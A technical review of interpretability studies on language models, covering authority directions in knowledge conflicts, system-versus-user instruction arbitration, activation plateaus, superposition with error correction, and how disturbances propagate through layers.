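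Directions from other kinds of authority, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus, also worked across most of these cues. First-person confidence was an exception. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed the model's choices by only 0.01, and the direction from this contrast had little effect on any of the cues.

These pushes were three to four times as large as the average natural difference, so they don't show how much the direction matters in an ordinary run.

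### Coordinate interchange and gap closure

To measure that, Shih and colleagues paired each high-authority prompt with the low-authority prompt that made the same false claim, then used coordinate interchange to swap their projections onto the authority direction. For example, if the low-authority activation has a projection of 2 and the high-authority activation has 7, one swap raises the low-authority projection by five and the reverse swap lowers the high-authority projection by the same amount. They repeated this at every second layer from 10 to 24, always using values from unedited runs.

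The score combines both swaps:

gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap,

where each term is a change in the share of prompts on which the model follows the context. Suppose the shares are 0.9 for high authority and 0.1 for low authority, a gap of 0.8. If the swaps change them to 0.6 and 0.4, the closure is (0.3 + 0.3) / 0.8, or 0.75.

A closure of 1 means the two shares have met, for example at 0.5. If the projection carried the entire effect of authority, the shares would trade places and the closure would be (0.8 + 0.8) / 0.8 = 2. Half the closure is therefore the average fraction of the authority effect that one swap reproduces.

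| Model | Gap closure | 95% interval | Share reproduced per swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% | 15% |

Swaps along random directions closed almost none of the gap, so natural variation along the authority direction seems to contribute to the choice. It accounts for about a third of the effect in Qwen and less in the other two models.

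Random directions are a weak control because activations vary little along most of them. Shih and colleagues also used directions taken from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. In Qwen, the best of these reproduced 5% of the effect per swap, compared with 35% for the authority direction. In Llama and OLMo, the authority direction was only 2.9 and 2.2 times as effective as the best such control. When the random directions were weighted to match the natural spread of activations, the authority direction was only 1.2 times as effective as them in Llama, and its advantage in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that this particular direction matters is therefore much stronger for Qwen than for Llama or OLMo.

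To see whether more directions would account for the rest, Shih and colleagues added up to three, taken from differences between conflict prompts, and tested them in Qwen on 24 subjects they had not used before. The share reproduced per swap rose from 33% with one direction to 69% with two, 76% with three and 84% with four.

But the added directions failed a specificity test. Shih and colleagues shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the directions 99 times. Every shuffled pair worked at least as well as the real pair, and 66 of the 99 shuffled sets of four worked at least as well as the real set. One possible reason is that activations on conflict prompts also vary with the answer the model is about to give. Directions along which these activations differ greatly may carry that answer, and copying it would change the outcome regardless of authority.

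### Transferring a direction or a value

An interchange inserts values along a direction, and either the values or the direction can come from a different task. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of, which shares no answers with the colour task, and tried several combinations in Qwen.

| Task tested | Direction from | Values from | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 0.57 |
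| Materials | Colours | Materials | 0.09 |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 0.76 |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 0.74 |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 0.21 |

Directions transferred poorly. On materials, the colour direction closed only slightly more of the gap than the best control, which closed 0.04. Values transferred well, and adjusting them to the scale of the material task didn't help (0.68). When Shih and colleagues broke the link between the inserted values and authority, the share of the gap closed fell to 0.08.

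Transferring a value is a fairly easy test, because the value is one number and the receiving task supplies the direction that gives it meaning. Replacing each prompt's value with the average for high or low authority worked about as well, at 0.70 to 0.77. The result therefore shows that high and low authority lie on roughly comparable scales in the two tasks, but not that anything more detailed carries over from individual prompts.

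The poor transfer of directions can be compatible with Lou and colleagues' finding that one vector works across datasets, because the two experiments measure different things. Lou and colleagues could choose how strongly to apply their vector, and a direction that only partly overlaps with the best one for a new task can still have a large effect if applied strongly enough. An interchange is limited to differences that occur naturally. Lou and colleagues' vector also represents whether a contradicting passage is present, not how authoritative it is.

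### Readable almost perfectly, with almost no effect

Shih and colleagues' last experiment used facts about states and countries. The stated authority of a claim again changed Qwen's choices, by 0.45 for countries and 0.49 for states. A direction estimated on one kind of fact separated high from low authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at all 28 layers. But swapping values along that direction at any single layer changed the choice by at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

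This is a clear case where a property can be read almost perfectly from a direction, but editing that direction has almost no effect. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use authority at these layers, because the direction came from the other domain and the edits covered one layer at a time instead of eight. Using a direction from another domain had already reduced the effect between colours and materials. Repeating the eight-layer interchange with a direction estimated on the same kind of fact would show whether the model doesn't use authority at these layers or the method weakened the effect.

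Shih and colleagues changed the prompt, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the edit. When they added redundant statements, such as statements that each place is itself, the effect of authority on the answers fell to 0.12 for countries and 0.07 for states. About 90% of the separation between high and low authority in the activations remained. The model still represented how authoritative the claim was, but its answer depended much less on it. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

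Other superficial changes can have even larger effects. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of the question could change the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised context-following from 29% to 93%, while in some newer models the same text lowered it. A signal that decides between context and memory in general would have to change along with these shifts. Measuring the knob's value on such prompts, without editing it, would test whether it does.

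### When system and user instructions conflict

Instructions can conflict much as facts do. Developers give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over what the user writes. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. When given only one of the instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 96% down to 10%, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama even followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message.

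A probe on Llama's activations at the last prompt token predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording style and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 points. Results for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were similar.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe this as an internal arbitration signal that can be read even when it doesn't control the response. But the probe learned to predict which instruction the model would follow, so it doesn't show that the system instruction retains any support when the model follows the user. The best probe was also at layer 26 of 32, where the response may already be largely determined.

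There is little evidence of a single signal for all such conflicts. In Qwen, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged 0.50 on the others, which is chance. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared system–user conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B with conflicts between social cues, such as a CEO against an intern or a majority against a minority. Probes predicted the outcome of both well from about layer 10, but the directions for system–user conflicts were almost perpendicular to those for social cues.

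Zeng also measured how far attention to each instruction raised or lowered the logit of the response's first word. Attention to one instruction raised the logit while attention to the other lowered it in 26% of system–user conflicts and 16% of majority–minority conflicts. In those cases, the instruction that raised the logit was the majority's in 72% of majority–minority conflicts, but the system prompt's in only 11% of system–user conflicts. The first word is often the same whichever instruction the model follows, so this is a rough measure for constraints such as length.

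Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence by adding a vector to the model's activations, calculated as the mean activation for majority conflicts minus the mean for system–user conflicts. The test was a question about China's capital, with one instruction to answer in fewer than five words and another to use more than 30. At high strength, the vector shortened the answer whichever instruction was in the system prompt. When the system prompt asked for the short answer, a random vector had a similar effect. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but with only one question, a general tendency towards shorter answers explains the result equally well.

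Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with a direction averaged from four probes, each trained on a different conflict. Adding it at layer 12 raised Llama's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. At a lower strength, the averaged direction produced 40% compliance, compared with 11% to 26% for the individual probes. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes at that layer produced 16%, so probe accuracy predicted poorly which direction would work.

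These percentages exclude broken text because it can inflate the compliance rate. One setting raised apparent compliance to 28%, but 98% of its responses were repetition loops. The automatic check could also be wrong about readable responses. In one case, the system prompt told the model to write in the present tense and the user told it to write in the past. The steered model answered in the future tense, and the check counted this as compliance because it found no past-tense verbs.

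The steering shows that activations at layer 12 can influence which instruction the model follows. A coordinate interchange could test whether natural variation in those activations has the same influence. The test would need pairs of prompts that differ only in how strongly the system prompt asserts its priority. On gpt-oss-20b, wording that declared the system prompt locked and absolute raised compliance by 27 points, so the test could measure how much swapping the coordinates reduces that difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same wording had almost no effect, so the test would need a different contrast.

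## How far an activation can be pushed before the output changes

Steering and interchange experiments look for edits that change an answer. To measure bounding, researchers disturb an activation and find how large the disturbance must be before the later layers' output changes. The required size depends on the direction of the disturbance, so some researchers also use it to look for the directions a model computes with.

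### Rotating an activation

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a short text. Save the residual stream at the last token after an early layer, and again after a late one.
2. Rotate the early activation by a small angle towards a chosen direction, put it back, and run the remaining layers.
3. Measure the distance between the new late activation and the saved one.
4. Repeat with larger angles and plot the distance against the angle.

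A rotation by the angle α gives

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u,

where a is the original activation and ‖a‖ its length. The vector u is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to a, scaled to length one.

For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), ‖a‖u is (−1, 3). Rotating the activation by 30° gives (2.10, 2.37), which still has a length of 3.16. In the earlier example with two words and no layers left to run, the answer changes from green to purple at about 27°. Adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) changes the answer only when the added vector has a length of 10, which makes the activation about four times as long as before.

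In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call this rotation a norm-matched perturbation. They hold the activation's norm, or length, fixed to separate its effect from that of direction. Later layers have less influence on a long activation than on a short one, so adding a vector to an activation can change the output just by changing the activation's length.

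### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of GPT-2 small after its first layer, using ten-token web texts. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves an activation by about two thirds of its length. They call this flat range an activation plateau. As a control, they drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Rotating these towards random directions changed the output immediately.

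KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are. Suppose "green" leads "purple" by 3 logits, and a disturbance reduces that lead to −1 in four steps of 1 logit each. The steps raise the divergence by 0.03, 0.14, 0.33 and 0.57. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar step-like curve for edits made just before the unembedding, where no later layers could correct the change. The researchers therefore prefer to measure the distance between late activations. By that measure, the curve rises gently and then sharply, and real activations still differ from artificial ones.

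Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random point. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to its own features. Heimersheim later became less confident of this, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) describes baseline effects that may explain most of the difference. With an improved baseline, the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders also no longer looked unusually disruptive. Whether a direction appears sensitive therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with.

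### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested what lies beyond the plateau around one real activation by moving in a straight line from it to another. They took the activations A and B at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer, and replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the final residual stream had moved.

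One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has stable regions where the output changes little, and that similar prompts share a region. The mixtures of two countries in Sonnet 4.5 produced a similar jump.

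These regions develop during training. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, randomly initialised OLMo models gave almost straight curves, and the curves became steeper as training went on. Larger models had steeper curves, and the curves stopped getting steeper earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The random networks also serve as a control for activation length, which changes along a straight line between two activations. Halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the activation is 29% shorter. If this change in length alone caused the jump, the jump should also appear before training.

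Stable regions also seem to be much larger than the polytopes described in earlier work, which are regions of activation space where every gate keeps the same sign. A gate is a number in the feed-forward sublayer that controls how much of a signal passes through. Between one prompt's activation and another's, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues inferred from this that one stable region covers many polytopes, but they did not measure the size of any region directly.

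They suggest that the boundaries follow differences in meaning, but their examples could also mean that the regions largely separate tokens. The pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, often a comma or "the", in otherwise unrelated passages, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mostly the token itself. When the experiment began after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

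Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who used rotations, do report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Neither group explains the difference.

### Building activations from features

If an activation is just a sum of features, an experimenter should be able to build one that has its own plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. They took the features active in a real activation and replaced each with another feature of the same weight, in three ways:

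- choosing the replacement at random
- choosing one that is active about equally often
- also matching how closely each feature's direction aligns with that of the strongest feature

They first used the results as targets. Starting from a real activation, they moved towards a target in up to 100 steps and recorded the step at which the late activation changed fastest. Every step had the same length in one version and covered 1% of the distance to the target in the other.

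| Target | Equal step length | Equal share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 51.7 |
| Features matched for frequency and alignment | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| Features matched for frequency | 49.9 | 57.1 |
| Random features | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 52.5 | 64.9 |

With steps of equal length, the activations with matched alignment came closest to real ones, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between features matter. Much of that advantage comes from these targets being nearer to the starting point. In the second version, random features did as well as the matched ones. All three constructions still came closer to real activations than random points did, so the features carry information about what the later layers respond to.

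The other test started from the synthetic activations. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed them in random directions, the output changed sooner than it did for real activations. Synthetic activations matched on both frequency and alignment had plateaus about as weak as those of random points, and those matched on frequency alone had even weaker ones. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors explained little of this. Real activations must therefore have some further structure that the synthetic ones lack, such as patterns in which features occur together. The experiment covered one layer of one small model.

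### Superposition and error correction

One explanation for plateaus begins with superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property, such as "written in French", that has its own direction. Two features can share a single number if one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. As long as they rarely occur together, a later layer can recover both by taking the positive part of the number and the positive part of its negative. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), this nonlinear readout becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

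In a wide residual stream, features can have nearly perpendicular directions. They still interfere, because a reading of one feature includes a little of every other active feature. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. If 50 features with such directions are active at strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature is typically off by about 0.11.

This error becomes a bigger problem when layers compute new features from the old ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) designs networks that do this. Each neuron receives a random subset of yes/no features and responds when at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons that receive two particular features shows whether both are present, for example whether a text is both French and a question. A few neurons can cover a very large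 number of pairs this way, but each result contains some error, which the next layer takes as input. If an interference of 0.01 doubled at every layer, it would exceed a full-strength feature after seven layers.

Hänni and colleagues solve this by placing an error-correction layer between successive computing layers. It pushes each reading back towards 0 or 1, so that 0.11 becomes almost 0 and 0.9 becomes almost 1. A network of width d can then compute with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the network has many layers. This works on nearly all inputs where few features are active.

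The result shows that correction is enough to keep such a network accurate, but it doesn't show that every network computing in superposition must work this way. It is also hard to apply to real models because it covers only yes/no features and neglects factors that can be large. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of these factors, in a bound for a single layer, is about 25 billion for a million features.

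Error correction would produce plateaus. A push in a random direction adds a little to many features, and if each addition is too small to change the value its feature is rounded to, the correction removes all of them. But Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for such a mechanism, since many other kinds of robustness would also produce them.

Their theory also predicts that a push concentrated on one feature will cross its threshold sooner than an equally long push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction, meaning that the network suppresses disturbances along features less than those along other directions. Testing for it doesn't depend on whether a probe can read a feature, which is an advantage because Hänni and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide random layers make every pairwise combination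 of features readable, including combinations that no later layer uses.

### Pure directions against mixtures

In their main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated Gemma-2-9B's activation after layer 2 and measured the distance at the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are more pronounced with more layers in between. For each direction and angle, they took the median distance over 30 five-token web texts.

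The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the lower of the two peaks, which guarantees that both directions cross it. As a result, the angle marks a point well into the rise, and even a curve without a flat part would have a plateau-breaking angle.

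They compared six kinds of direction. Three are candidates for features:

- Contrastive directions are differences of means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages.
- MELBO directions come from a search for the directions with the largest effect on a later layer.
- Autoencoder directions belong to the 33 most active features of a sparse autoencoder.

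The other three are controls:

- Principal-component directions are the axes along which ordinary activations vary most.
- Random directions favour no part of the space.
- Random-difference directions average 30 differences between randomly paired activations. They resemble contrastive directions in everything but the shared concept, which makes them the strictest control.

For each pair, they made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation, then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two. A mixing angle φ of 0° means only the first direction, 90° only the second, and 45° an even mixture. If the pure directions break the plateau at α₁ and α₂, they model the breaking angle α of a mixture as

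(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This equation describes a superellipse, which in these rescaled coordinates is a circle when p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. The exponent p is the only parameter left to fit. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes the difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p depends only on how mixtures of the two directions compare with each direction alone.

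At p = 2, pushes of the same length have the same effect in every direction. A push along one axis, (1, 0), and an even mixture of the same length, (0.71, 0.71), both have squares that add up to 1. The sum would be the same for any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane, so we can't tell from the response which axes the network uses. At p = 4, the fourth powers add up to 1 for the push along one axis but only 0.5 for the mixture, so the mixture has to be longer to have the same effect.

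Directions can differ in sensitivity even at p = 2, but not in the way superposition requires. Suppose the response is 4x² + y², with one feature along x and one along y. An even mixture of length one gives 2.5, while the y feature alone gives 1. In general, such a response has at most as many independent sensitivities as dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, it cannot be larger for the features than for all their mixtures.

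The size of the effect follows from the equation. If both directions are equally sensitive, then for an even mixture

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

For p = 2.4 this is 1.06, so the mixture needs about 6% more displacement, measured at right angles to the original activation. If the pure directions break the plateau at 20°, the mixture breaks it at about 21.2°. In the extreme case, where each direction has an independent threshold, p is infinite and the mixture needs 41% more.

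The fitted p was 2.40 for the wealth and gender directions. The table gives the results for all pairs, with the last column calculated from the median p.

| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra displacement for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
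| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal component | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The contrastive directions differ clearly from all three controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval begins at 2.01 and overlaps those of the controls. The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of change, and replaced rotations with additive pushes, the median p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.11 and 2.50.

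Gradually rotating 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. p should fall like this if it measures how closely a direction aligns with something the network treats differently.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a toy network that removes noise. It receives between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are active, and has only 1,024 neurons to remove the noise. Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the test directions away from those features.

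In the toy network, directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features had a p between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values from language models. The contrastive directions could therefore be imperfect approximations of features whose true p is higher. This result can't establish that, because the toy network differs from a language model in almost every respect.

The network is also designed for error correction. Its weights are random except for two scaling factors, and its neurons compute tanh³, so halving a small input cuts the output to about an eighth. The experiment confirms that the method detects error correction where it exists. Testing whether p also rises for other reasons would require toy networks that are robust without correcting interference.

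### Other ways to get the same result

A value of p above 2 doesn't require superposition, because thresholds tied to particular directions can also produce it. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two perpendicular features, and its output changes only when a push along one of the features exceeds 1. A push split evenly between the features must then have a length above 1.41 to change the output, so p is infinite, although the features don't overlap and there is no interference to correct. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that superposition with error correction leads to p > 2, but observing p > 2 is evidence for that mechanism only to the extent that other causes are unlikely.

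Ordinary robustness is one such cause. Small variations in a prompt often shouldn't change the next word, and a model trained on varied text may learn to give similar outputs for similar activations. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the contrast between real and artificial activations may mostly reflect unusual behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Robustness would explain the plateaus, but not by itself the difference between pure directions and mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that this difference shows that the model favours some directions, whatever causes the plateaus.

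They also consider that natural activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers may return disturbed activations to it. A single concept direction might run along the surface while a mixture of two leaves it. The random-difference control is evidence against the simplest version, because the random directions have the same covariance as real differences and still give a p near 2. It does not rule out a surface whose shape depends on the concepts involved.

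The fits are also consistent with a simpler explanation, a quadratic response. The mixtures always add both directions with a positive sign. Over that range, the response x² + y² − 0.22xy also makes an even mixture need 6% more displacement than a pure direction, and its boundary stays within about 1% of the one for p = 2.4. The median error of the fits was below 2% in every condition, but that is not precise enough to tell two such similar curves apart. However, interactions like the −0.22xy term should largely cancel over the 318 contrastive pairs unless most have the same sign. Reversing one direction in each pair would test the quadratic explanation. An even mixture would then need about 5% less displacement than a pure direction if the response is quadratic, but still 6% more if p is 2.4.

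Even if p reflects error correction, a direction with a high p isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They now consider p > 2 necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

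## How disturbances grow, shrink and get corrected across layers

The plateau experiments compared a disturbance early in the stack with its effect near the end. To explain the result, researchers have to follow the disturbance through the layers in between, because each layer can amplify it, shrink it, change its direction or add something that cancels part of it.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

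A layer's gain is the length of a small disturbance after the layer divided by its length before, and it depends on the direction of the disturbance. The largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian is the highest gain in any direction, and the smallest is the lowest. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value below 1, applying that same matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks any disturbance towards zero.

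The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) shows how far the two can differ. Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, but its singular values are 4.06 and 0.06. A disturbance that starts as (0, 1) has these lengths:

| Times applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 4.03 | 4.01 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Each application halves both numbers, but it also adds four times the old second number to the first, so the disturbance grows about fourfold before it decays. Only a non-normal matrix can do this when its eigenvalues are below 1. A normal matrix, such as any symmetric one, has singular values equal to the sizes of its eigenvalues, so one with these eigenvalues would halve every disturbance at every step.

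Eigenvalues are a weaker guide in a language model because each layer has a different Jacobian. Suppose the next layer has the transposed matrix, with rows (0.5, 0) and (4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are also 0.5, but the first layer turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5) and the next turns that into (2, 16.25), a total gain of about 16.

The residual stream also complicates the singular values. A layer adds its output to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what it adds. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that adding the identity raises every eigenvalue by 1 but doesn't change the singular values by a fixed amount. The gain depends on the angle between the disturbance and the layer's response to it. If the disturbance is (1, 0), a response of (0.5, 0) increases its length to 1.5, a response of (0, 0.5) increases it to about 1.12, and a response of (−0.5, 0) reduces it to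 0.5.

### From one layer to the whole stack

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were in complex pairs, so the layers rotate disturbances as well as scale them.

Llama's layers fell into three groups. In the first five, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest was about a million, and the Jacobians were strongly non-normal, like the example above. In the middle layers, the ratio dropped to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. In the late layers, the ratio rose again, but the Jacobians became more symmetric. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this symmetry as the overlap between the 64 input directions with the highest gain and the 64 output directions they map to. The overlap,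 which is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance, rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

Their own numbers support an explanation they reject, that late Jacobians look symmetric because the identity makes up more of them. Once they subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, and the remainder shrank relative to the whole Jacobian with depth. Late layers pass on much of a disturbance unchanged, and what they add to it is still non-normal.

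Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small early change on the final stream. To measure how many directions contribute to this effect, Fernando and Guitchounts used the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p),

where each p is one squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. If one is much larger than all the others, it is close to 1.

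In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the full stack of 32 layers. In Gemma, the full stack of 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. The Llama calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the true figure for the last layer could be well above 436.

The untrained OLMo checkpoint shows that training causes most of this collapse. It has the same architecture as the finished model but random weights, and its full stack had an effective rank of about 326, roughly eight times the trained model's 42. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, which fits only a comparison with the untrained model's last layer, where the effective rank was about 4,006.

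They also conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end", but a low effective rank doesn't imply that. Suppose a stack of layers amplifies one direction 100-fold and passes 99 others at their original strength. Its effective rank is 1.1, although all 100 directions reach the end. The measurement shows that a few directions have much higher gain than the rest, but it provides little evidence about whether a disturbance stays small.

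To find out what produces the collapse, they split each averaged Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part, then rescaled only the non-normal part. In the two-number example, this would change the 4 and leave both values of 0.5 alone. As a control, they replaced the non-normal part with a random matrix of equal size. The table gives the effective rank of the full stack.

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled | Random replacement |
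|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – |

The structure that training gives the non-normal part, rather than its size alone, accounts for much of the collapse. However, the edits changed only the matrices, not the running model, so they don't show how the collapse affects the output.

A further limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token, without the rest of the passage. With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, whatever the query. In normal use, a disturbance also acts by changing which earlier tokens the current one attends to, and the Jacobians leave this out.

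### Predicting gain with 32 numbers

If a few directions account for most of the gain, a much smaller linear model might predict how a disturbance spreads. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested this on GPT-2 in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*. They held the activations of all earlier tokens fixed, computed the Jacobian of each layer at the last token, and reduced it to 32 dimensions. The first dimension was a concept direction, such as toxicity, computed as a difference of means. They chose most of the others from the directions that a push along the first produces as it passes through the layers.

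The product of the small matrices predicts how much a push at any layer will change the final projection onto the concept direction. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared this prediction with the effect of small pushes in the full model. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gains across layers.

| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
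| GPT-2 medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The layer with the highest gain varied by task. For some concepts the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layer, and for others it was high across a broad band of middle and late layers. When Nettasinghe and Joseph used the predicted gains to spread a push over several layers, they usually needed between a half and a fifth of the energy (the sum of the squared pushes) that equal pushes at every layer took. Pushing only at the last layer often took ten times as much energy as spreading the push by predicted gain.

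They conclude that depth becomes easier to describe with a small linear model as language models grow. The evidence comes from three sizes of one old model family, and the results for the first two sizes are too close to suggest a smooth trend. A constant error in scale also doesn't affect either correlation, so a model that predicted twice the true gain at every layer would score 1. The results do show that, at least in GPT-2 large, a local linear description can predict where a small push along one direction has the most effect.

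### Turning an activation and rescaling it

Larger disturbances can change an activation's direction, its length or both. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared changes in direction and length in ten instruction-tuned models. Guda first set aside the direction of the predicted token and the few directions along which prompts differed most, which left a remainder spanning thousands of dimensions. At about an eighth of the model's depth, one edit shuffled the numbers in this remainder and flipped random signs, which keeps its length but destroys its direction. The other edit halved the remainder's length and kept its direction.

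Shuffling the remainder changed the output by 2.8 in KL divergence, about 60 times as much as halving it (0.047). But shuffling also moves the remainder further, by about 1.4 times its length compared with 0.5 times for halving. Normalisation also cancels much of the halving, because the remainder makes up most of the activation.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) removes the first of these problems by giving both kinds of disturbance the same length, 5.0. By the final layer, disturbances that turned the activation had grown to 123.8 and those that rescaled it had grown to 38.9. In this measurement, the network is therefore about three times as sensitive to changes in direction as to changes in magnitude. The growth of both kinds is also relevant to whether later layers correct them.

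### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

Layers sometimes undo part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody has disturbed the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They subtracted each layer's input from its output to get the layer's contribution to the residual stream. They computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

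For adjacent layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these similarities averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. For layers further apart, they were near zero or positive, as would be expected if layers mostly built on each other's output. The negative similarity between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Phi, the other two families, did not show it.

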